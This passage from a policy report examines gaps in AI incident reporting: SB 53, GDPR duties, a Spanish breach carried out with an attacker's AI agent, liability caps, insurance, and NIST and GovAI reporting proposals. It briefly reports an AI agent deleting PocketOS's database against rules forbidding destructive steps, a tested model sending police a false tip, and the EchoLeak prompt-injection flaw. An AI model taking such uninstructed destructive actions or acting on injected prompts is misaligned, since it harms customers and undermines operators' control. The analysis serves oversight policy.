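SB 53 can also turn some of a developer's promises into legal duties, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a company that kept a customer's prompts too long would not break this part of the law.

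### Failures that trigger no report

These laws don't cover many of the failures that matter to business buyers. The table assumes that each failure happened after September 2026 and involved data about people in the EU.

| Documented failure | Compulsory report? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed before any known attack | No | Nobody is known to have lost data or exploited the flaw |
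| Copilot summarising emails that customers had told it to exclude | Probably not | Microsoft says nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see |
| The agent that deleted PocketOS's database | Possibly, under the GDPR | Losing access to personal data can count as a breach, even if the company later recovers it |
| MiniMax recording web addresses from ZDR requests | Unclear | A company's own system kept the data, so there may have been no breach of security |
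| Intruders copying prompts at three inference providers | Yes, if the prompts contained personal data that put people at risk | Customers would report under the GDPR once the provider told them |

The public knows about EchoLeak because the researchers published their findings and Microsoft chose to issue a record. If Microsoft's own staff had found and fixed the flaw, the law would not have required them to tell anyone. Buyers therefore see an unknown fraction of the failures that would show how well a vendor's defences work.

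Even when a law requires a report, the deadline usually starts when the company discovers the problem. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the last few days of that delay. The three inference providers had the same problem, since they learned of their intruders from Dragos.

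### What the Spanish notification revealed

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent searched ordinary files for weaknesses, logged in and then looked for flaws in the application. It found one, changed personal data and opened invoices.

The agent in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) belonged to the attacker, although the headline could suggest that a company's own assistant had gone out of control. AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes the agent as a tool that a third party used to link the stages of an attack. It ran on a well-known language model, but the agency warned that this did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. The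 case was therefore a crime against an ordinary system and does not show whether a vendor protected its own customers. At most, it raises the question of whether the model's maker should have detected the misuse.

Because notification was compulsory, the agency learned of an attack that the victim had little reason to publicise. The agency then told the public, which the GDPR did not require. But its post omits the company, the model and the number of people affected, and all its facts come from the victim's notice, which the agency had not yet analysed. The agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, said that one notification could not establish a statistical trend.

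### Lawsuits, liability caps and insurance

A customer can sue for breach of contract without waiting for a regulator, but contracts usually cap damages at one year's fees, which often makes suing not worth the expense. For example, a customer that pays $200,000 a year and has a 60% chance of winning the full cap would recover $120,000 on average. If the lawsuit cost $150,000, the customer would lose an average of $30,000 by suing. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a customer that won would have to cover its legal costs.

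Customers with very large losses may try to get around the cap in court, though a small firm could hardly afford to. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike after a faulty update in July 2024 crashed computers worldwide, and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract limited liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which that limit might not apply. The case involved neither AI nor a data breach, but OpenAI's May 2025 business terms also made an exception to its cap for gross negligence.

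New EU product liability rules will do little to help business buyers. They cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after December 9, 2026, and claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, and the rules exclude damage to data used for professional purposes.

Insurance could make a vendor's promise worth more if the policy covers AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These clauses may matter less for data breaches, which companies usually insure separately. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that include errors-and-omissions cover, which pays when a company's professional services fail its customers. If a vendor with that exclusion agreed to cover losses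 of up to three times its yearly fee, it would have to pay them from its own funds.

Some insurers are starting to cover AI tools that perform poorly. Armilla, a Canadian startup, has sold cover through Lloyd's of London since 2025 that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. This protects buyers if a product deteriorates, but not if it was weak from the start. Buyers therefore have reason to ask for the policy's exclusions as well as its limit.

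### Proposals for shared reporting

Customers, insurers and regulators would benefit from better records of what goes wrong. Existing databases rely mostly on news reports, and several proposals would add reports from the companies themselves.

American officials have begun by trying to define an AI incident. At a workshop in May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, proposed separating attacks on an AI system, such as prompt injection, from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Anthropic and Microsoft had already told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST's findings from the workshop, published in November, list information sharing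 and clearer duties for developers, deployers and users among the topics for further work (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA had already issued guidance in October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, since the agent ignored rules against destructive steps. EchoLeak would not, because the agencies treat actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection as instructed. The guidance also defines near misses and advises companies to notify affected parties and the government, and to share information publicly. It mainly concerns training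 and testing, and it is voluntary, so a vendor could ignore it without penalty.

The White House has used stronger language. Hoefer reports that its AI task force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and that it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

Other proposals differ mainly in what companies would have to report:

- The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, for AI failures, accidents and security breaches. It cites reporting systems in cybersecurity, aviation and medicine as models.
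- A June 2026 draft of H.R. 9333, from the House Science Committee (2026), would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI *flaws*. EchoLeak would fit this scheme, even though nobody is known to have suffered harm.
- GovAI wants compulsory reports of near misses as well as incidents, including those that happen during testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious ones.
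- Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting must also reach openly available models and agents. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm.

Aviation offers two models. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest errors reported within ten days. A separate board investigates accidents, and US law bars the use of its findings on probable cause in lawsuits for damages. Cybersecurity has a public catalogue of software flaws and a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about threats. That law was close to expiring in November 2026, when the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy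 companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)).

Neither model fits AI neatly. In slides presented at NIST's workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) points out that AI failures depend heavily on the data and setting, and that their underlying cause is often hard to establish. A report about one company's invoice agent may therefore be less useful to other companies than a report about a cracked engine part is to an airline, which can check its fleet for the same fault. Reports on products such as Copilot should be more useful, because many customers use the same software.

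### Objections from companies

The most serious objection is that legal exposure discourages candour. Hoefer notes that a useful report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley's analysis of a Pentagon proposal, suggests that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models if the government reported the models' weaknesses widely. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would shield companies that report early and honestly.

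Legal protection for incident reports should be narrow, because a customer may need the same facts to win a contract claim. A vendor that could make its logs confidential by attaching them to a report could hide a broken promise. A better rule would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying records open to customers who sue. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which would help investigators and customers.

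Companies also object to filing the same facts several times. A breach of a coding agent that exposed personal data could require a report under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours and another under the GDPR within 72, to different authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for such reports, a 96-hour GDPR deadline, and notification only when the risk to people is high. The portal would save companies work with little downside for the public. The higher threshold would also save work, but regulators would hear about fewer breaches, and might not hear about cases like the Spanish one if the risk to people turned out to be modest.

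Finally, publishing details of incidents can help attackers. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law, which leaves buyers with a yearly summary. Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, as Cato did with ReLeak, but nobody expects a complete fix for prompt injection. For such weaknesses, a regulator could withhold the wording of an attack and still publish the product's name, the dates, the type of data exposed and the number of customers affected.
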